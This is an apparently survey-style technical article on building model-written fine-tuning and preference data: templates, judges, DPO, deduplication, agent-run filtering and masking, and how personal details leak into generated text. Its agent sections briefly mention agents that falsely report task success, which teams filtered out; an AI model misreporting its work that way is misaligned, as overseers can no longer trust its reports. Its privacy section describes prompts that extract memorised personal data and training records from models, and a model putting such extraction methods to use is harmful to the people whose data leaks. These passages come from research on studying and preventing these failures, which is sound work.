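# Generating supervision data with language models: privacy filtering, deduplication and human audits

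## What supervision data written by language models is

Supervision data consists of examples that show a language model what to do, or which of two answers is better. Developers use it for fine-tuning, a training stage that follows a much longer one on general text. A model trained only on general text continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning trains it to answer. People wrote most of the examples until about 2022, but other language models now write most of them for open models whose developers publish their training recipes.

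### Three kinds of record

The simplest record is a dialogue for the student, the model being trained, to imitate. In an invented example, a user writes that a sourdough loaf came out dense and asks why. The assistant says the dough may not have risen for long enough and asks how warm the kitchen was. The user replies that it was cold, and the assistant advises waiting until the dough has doubled. Training raises the probability that the student gives to the recorded answers by reducing the loss, −log P(answer | prompt). The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the student learns incorrect baking advice as readily as correct advice.

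A preference pair holds one prompt and two answers, labelled chosen and rejected. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a library notice. The chosen answer reads "From March the library closes at six on Fridays". The rejected one reads "The library is changing its hours", which leaves out what a visitor needs. A common way to train on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares the student with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage:

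Δ = log [P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)] − log [P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)]

Here P is the student's probability for an answer and P₀ is the frozen copy's. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β controls how far the student may move from the copy. At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. If someone swapped the labels by mistake, training pushes the student towards the worse answer.

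A feedback trajectory records an attempt, the feedback on it and a revised attempt. It can also record the actions of an agent (a model that works through tools such as a browser or a command line) and their results. For example, a trajectory might begin with a request for a function that averages a list of numbers. The first version divides the total by the count and crashes when tested on an empty list, so the second version handles that case separately. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes similar repair records that contain a reference program, a faulty version for a graphics chip, the error message and a corrected version.

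When records are long, developers also have to decide which parts the student should imitate. NVIDIA's team left mediocre answers in the early turns of some conversations and trained only on the last answer, so that the student would learn to cope with a poor start. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's team did not train on bad tool calls, even when the agent had reached its goal.

### Generators, judges, templates and seeds

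The generator is the model that writes the records; much of the literature calls it the teacher. A judge is a model that scores, ranks or rejects what the generator wrote. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used separate models for these roles. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations with two candidate final answers, a 32-billion-parameter judge voted on each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and three other models served as students. Often one model fills several roles. In NVIDIA's chat data, for example, the same model writes the candidate answers and plays the user.

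Generation usually starts from a template, a fixed prompt with slots that a program fills in for each record. A minimal template might be "Write a question that PERSONA would ask about TOPIC, then answer it as FORMAT". A seed is a human-written or real example that generation starts from, such as a hand-written task, a question from a public chat log or a change to a software project.

### The production line

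A typical line has six stages:

1. A program fills the template from the seeds, and the generator writes a record for each filled prompt.
2. A script checks the format of each record and strips out the text that the template contributed.
3. Detectors search for personal information, and the program deletes it or puts invented details in its place.
4. Classifiers and judges screen out offensive and harmful records.
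5. A comparison across the corpus removes near-duplicates, which repeat another record almost word for word or in meaning.
6. People read an audit sample, a set of records drawn from what remains, and estimate how many are faulty.

Stripping template text before deduplication, rather than after it, can change which records are kept. Two records on unrelated subjects might share 90 fragments of template text and have 5 fragments each of their own. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either, is 90/100, or 0.90. CuratorKIT, an open-source pipeline that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe, treats records with a similarity of 0.85 or more as near-duplicates by default, so it would remove one of them. If the template text were stripped first, their similarity would be zero and both would stay. The Allen Institute for AI had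 a similar problem while preparing the data for *Olmo 3* (2025). When its team removed training records that overlapped with test questions, it had to ignore common generic phrases and runs of mathematical symbols because they produced false matches.

Replacing names can cause the opposite error. CuratorKIT keeps an invented name consistent within a record but chooses names anew for each record. Two identical records can therefore end up with different names, and a later search for exact copies will miss them.

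The order of the steps also depends on how much compute they take. CuratorKIT cleans the source material before generation, so the generator doesn't process records that would be removed anyway. It starts with the check that takes the least compute, rejecting records that contain passwords or keys, then replaces personal details, and then rejects toxic text. The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which prepares records of coding agents, keeps only trajectories that scored above a set reward and applies fixed rules to them. A judge reviews only the cases that the rules flag as doubtful, and unresolved cases are excluded. Filters are still needed after generation, because a generator can produce a telephone number or an insult that wasn't in the source material. The audit comes last so that its sample is drawn from the corpus that will be used for training.

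### From hand-written examples to generated ones

The older way to get supervision data was to pay annotators. To train Llama 2, Meta used tens of thousands of human-generated instruction examples and about a million human comparisons between answers, according to *LAB* (2024).

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, used a much smaller human contribution. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, which formed the initial pool. In each round, they drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated in earlier rounds, and used them as examples in a prompt that asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions, and for most tasks it wrote the input first. For classification tasks, that order produced lopsided data. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, the inputs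 GPT-3 wrote were usually correct sentences. For these tasks, the team had GPT-3 write the label first and then an input to match. Filters discarded malformed records and instructions too similar to existing ones, and the remaining tasks joined the pool for the next round.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this output, which GPT-3 itself had generated. On 119 unseen tasks, its score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained with private user data and human annotation, scored 40.8. GPT-3's score rose even though only about half of the records in a sample the team checked were correct in every field.

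Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in the same month, applied the idea to feedback. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of written principles. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), this improved safety without extensive human feedback. In 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca by running a simplified Self-Instruct loop with a stronger OpenAI model and fine-tuning Meta's small LLaMA on the output, so the generator and the student were now different models. UltraChat extended generation to whole conversations, with a model also writing the user's turns. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to score candidate answers along several dimensions and write comments on them. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes the result as a source of large preference corpora.

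By June 2024 the proportions had reversed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the model's fine-tuning and preference data was generated, and that the whole process used about 20,000 human-annotated records.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Few recent reports give a single percentage for how much of their supervision data models wrote, and figures that look like one need careful reading. The tables for Olmo 3 are the clearest. Its 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering was fine-tuned on 2,268,468 records. The prompts, some written by people and some by models, came from existing open collections, while the reasoning and answers came mainly from two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Prompts from WildChat, a public log of real people's conversations with a chatbot, account for under 4% of the records. In such a corpus, "human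 data" often means that a person wrote the question and a model wrote the answer.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* doesn't give an overall share of model-written data either, but it names a model that generated data for most subjects. Models from DeepSeek wrote 3.7 million mathematical solutions, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 3.5 million reasoning traces for competitive programming. Meta's team describes the fine-tuning data for Muse Glimmer only as a mixture of generated and human material.

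The largest of these corpora belongs to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its data for the middle and final stages of training contains 106 million documents and trajectories. The team's own pipelines supplied 75% of the trajectories. The rest came from public datasets, which may also contain generated text.

Organisations also reuse each other's supervision data. The fine-tuning data of *Motif 3* (2026) comes primarily from datasets that NVIDIA released, and the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuse Olmo 3's recipe of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. A fault in one laboratory's generator can therefore reach models from organisations that never ran it.

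*It's All Training* (2026) takes the trend furthest by removing the separate fine-tuning stage. Its models train from the start on generated text that includes instructions and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained this way scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models that were trained on Wikipedia or educational documents and then fine-tuned. The comparison covers only small models.

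### Why developers do it

People generate supervision data with language models first of all to save money and time. In 2024, NVIDIA's team called human collection slow and costly. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a generated preference pair for helpfulness at about one cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled one.

Control matters nearly as much, since developers who wait for real users can't choose what those users ask or how they ask it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of generated data in fine-tuning to the ease of producing large amounts for a specific, often narrow, objective. For tasks in a web browser, the K2-Horizon team fixed the user's intent, the difficulty and the vagueness of each request in advance, because an unconstrained generator drifted towards short look-up questions.

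Generated data can also reduce the need for real users' private data. An assistant that handles e-mail needs practice on e-mail, and few people would share their inboxes. The Muse Glimmer team built invented people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of correspondence, appointments and documents. Its stated reasons were the scale and resources that collecting real data would require, so privacy was a side benefit. In practice, privacy is the weakest of the three reasons to generate data. Both Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra draw prompts from WildChat, so real people's words enter at the seed stage, including whatever personal details they chose to reveal.

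### What the checks have to establish

The K2-Horizon team writes of its corpus, "Much of the data we used is unverified." It argues that unverified trajectories still teach useful habits such as planning and recovering from errors, and it relies on strict automatic checks of format and behaviour. In the largest run of its search conversations, 668,591 of 673,040 records (99.3%) passed. The filters mostly tested for malformed structure, garbled characters, empty turns, refusals and stray markup, so a fluent, well-formed answer passes all of them even if it is false.

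Human reading fills little of the gap. When NVIDIA's team translated its safety data into six languages, people inspected the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to confirm that an automatic filter was removing clear failures. This is a sensible test of the filter, but it doesn't estimate how many errors remained in the translations that scored in between.

The K2-Horizon corpus is too large for anyone to read in full. It contains 1.17 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 29,000 working years to read it once. Builders of such corpora therefore depend on filters and small samples, and at every stage of the pipeline they face the question of how much confidence in the whole corpus these can justify.

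## Producing dialogues and feedback records from fixed templates

One template can produce hundreds of thousands of prompts, so any flaw in its fixed text recurs across the corpus. Banerjee and colleagues published their templates with record counts, token counts and prices, so readers can trace their corpus from the first prompt to the trained student. They built two sets of preference pairs, one of helpful conversations and one of short summaries of Reddit-style posts.

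### What goes into the slots

In the helpfulness template, only the persona changes from one opening message to the next. A program draws it at random from Persona Hub, a public collection of character descriptions, and the prompt tells the generator to open a conversation with an AI assistant as that character. This is meant to produce variety, since a beekeeper should ask for different things than a tax lawyer. Other teams tailor the persona more closely. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) generated cybersecurity training data and had the generator propose personas to suit each seed document, such as a student learning defensive security. For *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's team started from a sampled age, region and set of personality scores, which a model expanded into a full profile. For some profiles, the team also showed the model a random piece of text and asked for a persona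 who might have written it.

A persona only hints at a topic, because a beekeeper may also want a pasta recipe. Banerjee and colleagues accepted this for conversations, but their template for posts requires content from which a reader can infer the writer's job or situation. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ISE*, controlled the topic directly when they generated records for agents that work in a computer's operating system. Their program draws one of 965 personas, two or three of ten domains, three to six of 131 tasks and a level of complexity. A model then phrases the combination as a request. More than 10¹¹ combinations are possible, but this number overstates the variety because it includes combinations that differ in only one task. When they drew requests from only three of the ten domains, the student's success rate on 114 test tasks fell from 37.7% to 28.9%, compared with 19.3%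 without any fine-tuning.

Every helpfulness prompt includes the same style example, a conversation from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences in which a user asks why people love coffee and the assistant gives short, tentative answers. The generator has to use it as a guide to style and format and write a "completely new" conversation on another topic. The example helps the generator match the layout and length of the human data, but it also means that a single conversation influences the tone of more than 200,000 others. Self-Instruct avoided this by drawing new examples from its pool during generation.

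The instruction states the task and, often at greater length, what to avoid. The template for posts specifies 200 to 400 words with concrete details, forbids titles and introductory remarks, and requires varied openings. Instructions can be removed from the finished record. To train an assistant that shares only necessary information when it writes to other people, *Muse Glimmer 30B* gave the generator detailed privacy instructions and deleted them before training. The student then sees careful behaviour without the instructions that produced it, and learns to behave that way by default. The paper also discarded records in which the generator shared too much, left out something necessary or didn't finish the task.

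Finally, the template specifies an output format that a script can read. Banerjee and colleagues' judge, for example, must return the letter A or B and an explanation in two labelled fields. The format can also affect later test scores. Ovadia and colleagues avoided multiple-choice layouts because most of their test questions are multiple-choice, and a student model trained on that layout might score better without having learned more about security.

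### Three ways to write a conversation

Banerjee and colleagues generated their helpfulness conversations one message at a time. The generator first wrote the user's opening message. A second prompt, containing the coffee example and the conversation so far, produced the assistant's reply, and another produced the user's next message. The conversations ran for one to three turns. For the last reply, the program sent the prompt twice with different random seeds, and the two results became the candidate answers in a preference pair.

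The generator receives each reply before it writes the next message, so the user can respond to what the assistant wrote. In one published conversation, a user asks how to set up lighting and cameras on a film set. The assistant replies that there are a few things to consider but doesn't name any, so the user asks what they are. The drawback is that every call sends the example and the conversation again, which gives the generator more text to process. For the helpfulness set, it processed almost twelve tokens for each one it wrote.

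In longer conversations, a model trained as an assistant also tends to slip back into that role when it plays the user, and offer help instead of asking for it. It may also assume that an earlier step succeeded and ask for changes to a file that doesn't exist. Luo and colleagues instructed their simulated user to stay in the user's position, match the persona's way of speaking, introduce one request at a time and respond to the agent's latest message. Because the agent runs real commands, its messages can report real failures. In one record, a code-hosting service rejects the agent's access token, and the simulated user stops trying to fetch the remote files and continues with the local ones.

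A search of 202,997 user messages for 23 stock assistant phrases flagged only 40, though it would miss any slip worded differently. The later turns seem to be worth generating. When Luo and colleagues cut every record after the first user turn, the student's success rate fell from 37.7% to 28.1%. The student could complete the first subtask but failed when the user later referred to "that script you just wrote". Luo and colleagues call the result indicative rather than strictly controlled.

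A generator can also write the whole conversation in one call. Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues (2026) did this in *Turnslide* for conversations in which an assistant uses tools. Two turn-by-turn methods averaged 34 and 107 calls per conversation. Using a single call avoids much of the repeated processing of the same text, but no separate user reacts to the assistant's mistakes. The generator also has access to the plan for the user's later requests when it writes an early reply, so the conversation may run more smoothly than a real one.

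*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) builds conversations from user messages written independently of one another. GPT-4.1 was given a prompt from WildChat and wrote further user messages from that prompt alone. Some were paraphrases, as if a dissatisfied user had asked again, and others were related questions. A program placed these before the original prompt to make conversations of two to eight user turns, and a model supplied the assistant's replies. Since the original prompt comes last, existing preference pairs for it remain usable. Because no user message depends on a reply, the conversation can't drift, but the user also never follows up on what the assistant said, for example by asking it to shorten the second item on a list.

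Graf and colleagues tested these conversations on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One measure compares a student's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same question asked alone, so a student that the conversation neither helps nor hinders scores 50%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 stacked conversations raised the score from 30.1% to 42.9%, while a mixture of the same size that included turn-by-turn conversations reached 41.9%. The gap was wider on a second measure, which uses GPT-4's answers for comparison: the stacked conversations scored 24.1% and the mixture 20.7%. However, the test conversations also consist of self-contained questions on related subjects, which favours the stacked conversations.

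The fine-tuning also lowered the student's score for following instructions from 81.3 to 76.7 and its score on a general-knowledge test from 66.7 to 61.4. When Graf and colleagues instead used 10,000 stacked conversations as preference pairs, both scores stayed within about a point of those of a model trained without them, and the conversation score rose from 35.0% to 41.2%. They therefore recommend preference training or a stronger generator.

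### Repairing the format

Generators break format rules even when the template states them plainly. Banerjee and colleagues' generator sometimes omits the speaker label, so a script inserts it. When the generator continues into the next speaker's message, the script cuts the text where the next label begins. The generator also adds remarks to its posts such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post", which the template forbids, and pattern matching removes them from the beginning and end of each text.

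A length filter then discards generated records whose token lengths don't fit the distribution in the human dataset. This reduced the average length from 227 to 180 tokens for helpfulness and from 488 to 402 for summarisation. The filter also makes it less likely that length alone explains a difference between generated and human records. A last filter discards records with overused phrases.

Banerjee and colleagues write that these steps removed roughly half of the raw records across both tasks. This matches their counts for helpfulness, which fell 51%, from 214,528 candidates to 105,882, but summarisation fell only 28%, from 154,432 to 110,448.

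Records of agent runs need further cleaning. For *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's team collected runs from the training of a larger model and removed rewards and graders' comments that the student should never see. The team also excluded runs that mentioned the larger model's identity, in case the student adopted it, and runs with a malformed tool call or a broken sequence of messages.

All these checks concern form. The film-set conversation passed them even though its first reply promises a few things to consider and names none.

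### Choosing between two answers

The labelling judge receives the conversation and both candidate answers and picks the more helpful and honest one. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the order across its 32 votes. The answer with more votes became the chosen one. On average, 91.9% of the votes for a helpfulness pair, or about 29 of 32, agreed with its final label. The figure for summaries was 88.1%.

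Pairs with 16 votes on each side have no winner, and dropping them reduced the helpfulness set from 105,882 pairs to 105,128. (The main text of the paper gives 105,005.) This removes few of the doubtful cases, since a judge voting at random would tie on only 14% of pairs and still label the other 86%. A pair that wins by 17 votes to 15 also counts as much in training as one that wins by 32 to 0. Requiring a minimum margin would remove more of the doubtful labels but would also shrink the dataset.

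The 32 votes account for nearly all of the cost. Generating the helpfulness candidates cost $15.56 at commercial rates, while judging them cost $1,052.67. The judge gave 3.4 million verdicts and wrote about 390 tokens for each, because the template requires a rationale as well as a letter. With eight votes instead of 32, the cost per pair would fall from about one cent to about a quarter of a cent, though the labels would be less stable.

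Graf and colleagues made new pairs without a judge. They took the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, such as the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. This costs less, but some labels will be wrong because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. A judge can also score single records instead of comparing two. Ovadia and colleagues removed every record that scored below 8 out of 10 for overall quality. The same model had written the records and judged them, so it may have missed errors caused by its own gaps in knowledge.

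All of these methods require deciding how many examples to make from each source text. In early trials, Banerjee and colleagues made many summary pairs from each post, and a few posts came to dominate the dataset. They then generated a new post for every pair.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy human or generated preference pairs. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 generated helpfulness pairs. They assumed a price of $1.30 per human pair, based on a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 on roughly 39,000 to 45,000 records of crowd workers trying to provoke harmful answers. Their conclusions are the same for any human price between $1.00 and $1.60.

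They trained three student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. A separate judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each student's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred answers in an existing human dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the student won.

Generated pairs produced most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. The helpfulness win rates of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 then levelled off, and Olmo 3's fell from 0.876 to 0.794 when the budget rose to $1,000. Human pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, left the models close to their starting level at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human pairs, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best results with generated pairs, but Olmo did not.

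On summarisation, human pairs never matched generated ones at any budget. Llama reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human pairs and 0.72 with generated ones. Small amounts of human data did harm, as when Qwen's win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after 230 pairs. It took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Mixing the sources didn't help either. With 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget spent on human pairs and the rest on generated ones, Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.56, below its best result with either source alone.

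Human feedback isn't always good training data. Training on pairs from another dataset, which uses Reddit votes to decide which comment is better, made all three helpfulness students worse. A comment can win votes because it is funny or because many people saw it, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

The plateau probably occurs because one 8-billion-parameter model wrote every record and one judge labelled them, so later records add less and less. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its helpfulness answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The format repairs don't check for unfinished sentences. Such a check would be easy to add, though Banerjee and colleagues didn't test whether unfinished records caused the decline.

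These results depend on the judge that decides the wins. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task to check it. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, while the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time. Some agreement arises by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for it:

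κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two people on helpfulness, chance agreement was about 0.52, so κ is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. On summaries, κ was 0.21, so they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The judge's κ with each person ranged from 0.30 to 0.56 across the two tasks. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as these two people agree with each other, but a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. The check also covers only the judge that measured the wins. Nobody compared the labelling judge's 105,128 decisions with human ones, and all 32 votes on a decision could agree and still be wrong.

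The generated helpfulness records also had an advantage because their template took its example from the dataset that supplied the test prompts, and the length filter matched their lengths to that dataset. This can't fully explain their results, because human pairs from the same dataset did worse than HelpSteer3. The study supports using generated pairs on a small budget, at least for student models of this size and with a possibly biased model judging the wins. A stronger generator might raise the plateau, but Banerjee and colleagues tried only one.

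### Critique and revision

Unlike preference pairs, which record only which answer is better, feedback trajectories include the reason. Three linked templates can produce them. The first prompts for an attempt, the second inserts that attempt into a slot and prompts for its faults, and the third inserts both the attempt and the criticism and prompts for a revision. Constitutional AI uses a written principle as the standard for the criticism. A developer can train the student on the revision alone, or treat the first attempt as rejected and the revision as chosen. Both options assume that the revision is better, but if the criticism includes a fault that doesn't exist, the revision can make a correct answer wrong.

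Mathematics avoids this problem because a program can check the final answer. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used feedback during reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of the correct ones relative to the wrong ones. If all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common with hard problems. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts fails all eight 66% of the time.

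Li and colleagues ask for feedback only in that case. GPT-4o reads the failed attempts and writes two fields, "Issue" for the main mistake and "Fix steps" for a plan to correct it, without giving the answer. If it gave the answer, the model could succeed by copying it. A program places the feedback in a fixed slot at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model makes eight new attempts. If the feedback raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, the chance that all eight fail drops from 66% to 17%. The loop allows two rounds of feedback. Training then proceeds in one of three ways:

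- If some of the new attempts succeed, the model learns from the difference between them and the failures.
- If all of them succeed, the program pairs them with failed attempts from the previous round, much as in DPO.
- If none succeed, the problem is skipped.

The training loss leaves out the feedback itself, so the model learns to solve problems rather than to write GPT-4o's comments.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model averaged 50.3% on eight tests before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on critiqued and revised answers raised this to 53.1%, and reinforcement learning without feedback raised it to 61.2%. Another reinforcement learning method that uses critiques, but doesn't reserve them for complete failures, reached 63.7%. MulFeRL reached 68.4% but needed more resources to train than the other methods. Its results depended heavily on the quality of the feedback. The average was 65.6% when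 an untrained copy of the student wrote the feedback, and 61.3% when a 1.7-billion-parameter model did, about the same as with no feedback.

### Keeping, dropping and masking agent runs

In *OpenSearch-VL*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built records for agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. They checked both the outcome and the process, because an agent can search sensibly and still draw the wrong conclusion. It can also guess correctly after useless searches, and a model trained on that run would learn the useless searches too.

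The researchers made the questions first. A program followed links between Wikipedia articles for two to four steps, and GPT-4o wrote a question connecting the first article to a fact in the last. The pipeline then replaced the first article's name with a picture and the names of the articles in between with descriptions. For example, a question might show a building and ask where its architect's teacher was born. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without tools or with a single image search. This filtering makes the outcome check more meaningful, because a correct answer usually requires a real search.

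Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each remaining question five times with working tools. GPT-4o compared the final answers with the known ones and rejected runs with wrong answers. GPT-5.4 then judged how the remaining runs used their tools, whether their reasoning matched what the tools returned, and whether they repeated steps needlessly. The two checks left 36,592 runs, averaging 6.3 tool-using turns. When Chen and colleagues left out the question filters, the student's average score on three tests fell from 64.6 to 56.4. They kept both run checks in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.4's check adds.

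Many tasks have no known answer to check against. Luo and colleagues kept a run only if the simulated user declared the task complete before reaching a limit on turns, which left 23,132 runs from about 50,000 requests. They describe this as a signal that doesn't depend on a language model. The commands and their errors are real, but the simulated user is a language model that judges completion from the conversation, so it may declare an unfinished task complete if the agent wrongly reports success. For *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's team generated a scoring guide for each task and used a separate judge to remove runs with invented facts or false reports of success.

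Rejecting whole runs wastes good material. Suppose that an agent makes six tool calls, gets the third one wrong, notices the error and finishes the task. Dropping the run loses five good calls, and training on all of it teaches the mistake. The alternative is to mask the bad step by multiplying each token's loss by 0 or 1:

loss = −Σ mₜ log P(tokenₜ | everything before it)

Here mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the third call and 1 for the agent's other tokens. The bad call and its error message remain in the student's input, so the student learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. Meta's team masked bad tool calls and poor searches of the agent's memory in this way. Developers commonly mask the tools' replies too, as Chen and colleagues did, because the student will receive such replies rather than write them.

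In a later stage of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues compared dropping collapsed runs with masking only the part after the collapse. They treated three failed tool calls in a row as the point of collapse. Standard training on the full runs gave an average score of 67.6, dropping the collapsed runs gave 67.7, and masking gave 69.1. The score reached 71.8 when they also stopped training from penalising the sound steps before the collapse. This supports keeping the good part of a failed run, although it doesn't directly test masking single steps in successful runs.

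### Writing an agent run in one call

Running real tools makes records more reliable, but someone has to build an environment for each new set of tools, and every step needs another call to a model. Fainman and colleagues wanted to train small models for one set of tools at a time, so they looked for a method that needed less labor and computation. Their generator writes the user's messages, the tool calls and the tools' replies in one pass, without running the tools.

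The main danger is an impossible sequence of tool calls, such as a booking before the user has logged in. To prevent this, a model first reads the tool descriptions and a few example conversations, then draws up a finite-state machine, which lists the conditions the system can be in, the tools each condition allows and how each tool changes the condition. In one example, a car's engine starts only if the doors are locked and the brake pedal is down. A program then takes a random walk through the machine, picking only tools that the current condition allows. It adjusts the probabilities so that all tools appear about equally often. To make the tasks harder, it also inserts instructions at random points to look something up or do some arithmetic before the next call.

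The resulting plan fills the main slot of the template. The generator receives the sequence of tools, number of turns, tool descriptions and examples, and returns the conversation in a fixed format with exactly one tool call in each assistant message. A script checks the tool names and parameters and removes duplicates. It rejects only about 2.3% of the conversations.

Fainman and colleagues compared the method with ToolFlow and APIGen-MT, two turn-by-turn methods. They allowed each method 20 million tokens to generate conversations about a stock-trading tool, then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on the resulting data.

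| Method | Model calls per conversation | Tokens per conversation | Conversations generated | Test conversations fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnslide | 1.0 | 27,724 | 721 | 70.7% |
| ToolFlow | 34.3 | 99,846 | 200 | 63.4% |
| APIGen-MT | 107.2 | 184,304 | 109 | 53.7% |

The savings are clear, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The Turnslide student had more than three times as many training conversations as either rival, so its lead may come from quantity rather than quality. Three judges did rate Turnslide's conversations slightly higher, at 3.34 out of 5 against 3.03 and 3.04. Fainman and colleagues also rebuilt both rivals because they found no public code, and tested only one set of tools.

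A wider experiment, covering five sets of tools and two student models, tested the effect of the plan. Students trained on conversations written from the state machine were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on conversations written without a plan, but the gain was uneven. On the trading tool, the share of fully correct conversations rose from 0% to 56.8% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The Qwen model used in the comparison with the rivals scored 52.6% before fine-tuning and 51.5% after it. Fainman and colleagues have not yet explained why the same Qwen model reached 70.7% in the other experiment.

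## How personal information gets into generated text

Templates for bookings, insurance claims or e-mails need names, telephone numbers and addresses, and some of those that a generator supplies belong to real people. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, give the example of a generated e-mail in which John Smith tells Jane that his new number is 212-555-1234. If someone really has that number, there are three possible explanations:

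- The generator memorised the number during training. The owner may have posted it on a web page years earlier and never dealt with the developer. To show this, an auditor needs the training text, and has to find that the generator produces numbers from it more often than similar numbers that were never in it.
- The generator copied the number from a real e-mail in its prompt. This harms the customers, patients or users whose records the developer used as seeds. An auditor can detect it by comparing the output with the prompts.
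- The generator made the number up, and it happens to be someone's. A stranger may then get unwanted calls, or find their name attached to an invented debt or illness. The evidence for this is a match with a real person whose data the generator never received.

The e-mail looks the same in all three cases, so finding a real number in a corpus doesn't reveal how it got there.

### Details memorised in training

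Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured memorisation in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They checked 483 e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from that text by hand, then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced about 20% of the e-mail addresses but only 3% to 5% of the telephone numbers.

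A model can complete an e-mail address exactly without having memorised it, because it can often guess the address from a person's name and employer in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in 32 languages, using models trained on a public corpus. They scored the overlap between the prompt and each address or telephone number from 0 to 1. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the e-mail addresses. The average overlap was 0.90 for those it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. For many of the telephone numbers it completed, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

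Luo, Chen and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to data generation, where a template rarely contains the text that surrounds someone's address on a web page. They asked the models to list personal e-mail addresses or telephone numbers, without naming anyone, and sampled about 328 million tokens. Depending on the model and the type of detail, between 0.23% and 0.77% of the results matched real addresses or numbers in the training corpus. Some matches may be coincidences, because some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@", and the models had not completed any of the matched details in the other tests.

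They conclude that this kind of leakage is negligible. The rate is low, but a large corpus can still contain many matches. The largest model's rate for telephone numbers was 0.28%, so a million generated numbers would include about 2,800 real ones. These models are also smaller than the generators developers use now, and Subramani and colleagues found that memorisation increased with model size.

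Generators may also reproduce data from their own fine-tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting open models with only the markers that normally open a conversation. The models produced text close in meaning to records from their later training stages, even where the wording differed. Data from those stages can include real people's messages, such as the WildChat prompts in Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. However, similar meaning isn't evidence that the models reproduce names or numbers.

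### Details copied from the prompt

Copying is much more common when the prompt contains real documents. In *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, Zhao and Field (2025) gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model three real cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it write another. Half of the generated passages contained at least one identifying detail from the prompt, and on average 31% of the identifying details in a prompt reappeared. This setup is probably close to the worst case, because the model was small and was continuing a pattern without instructions.

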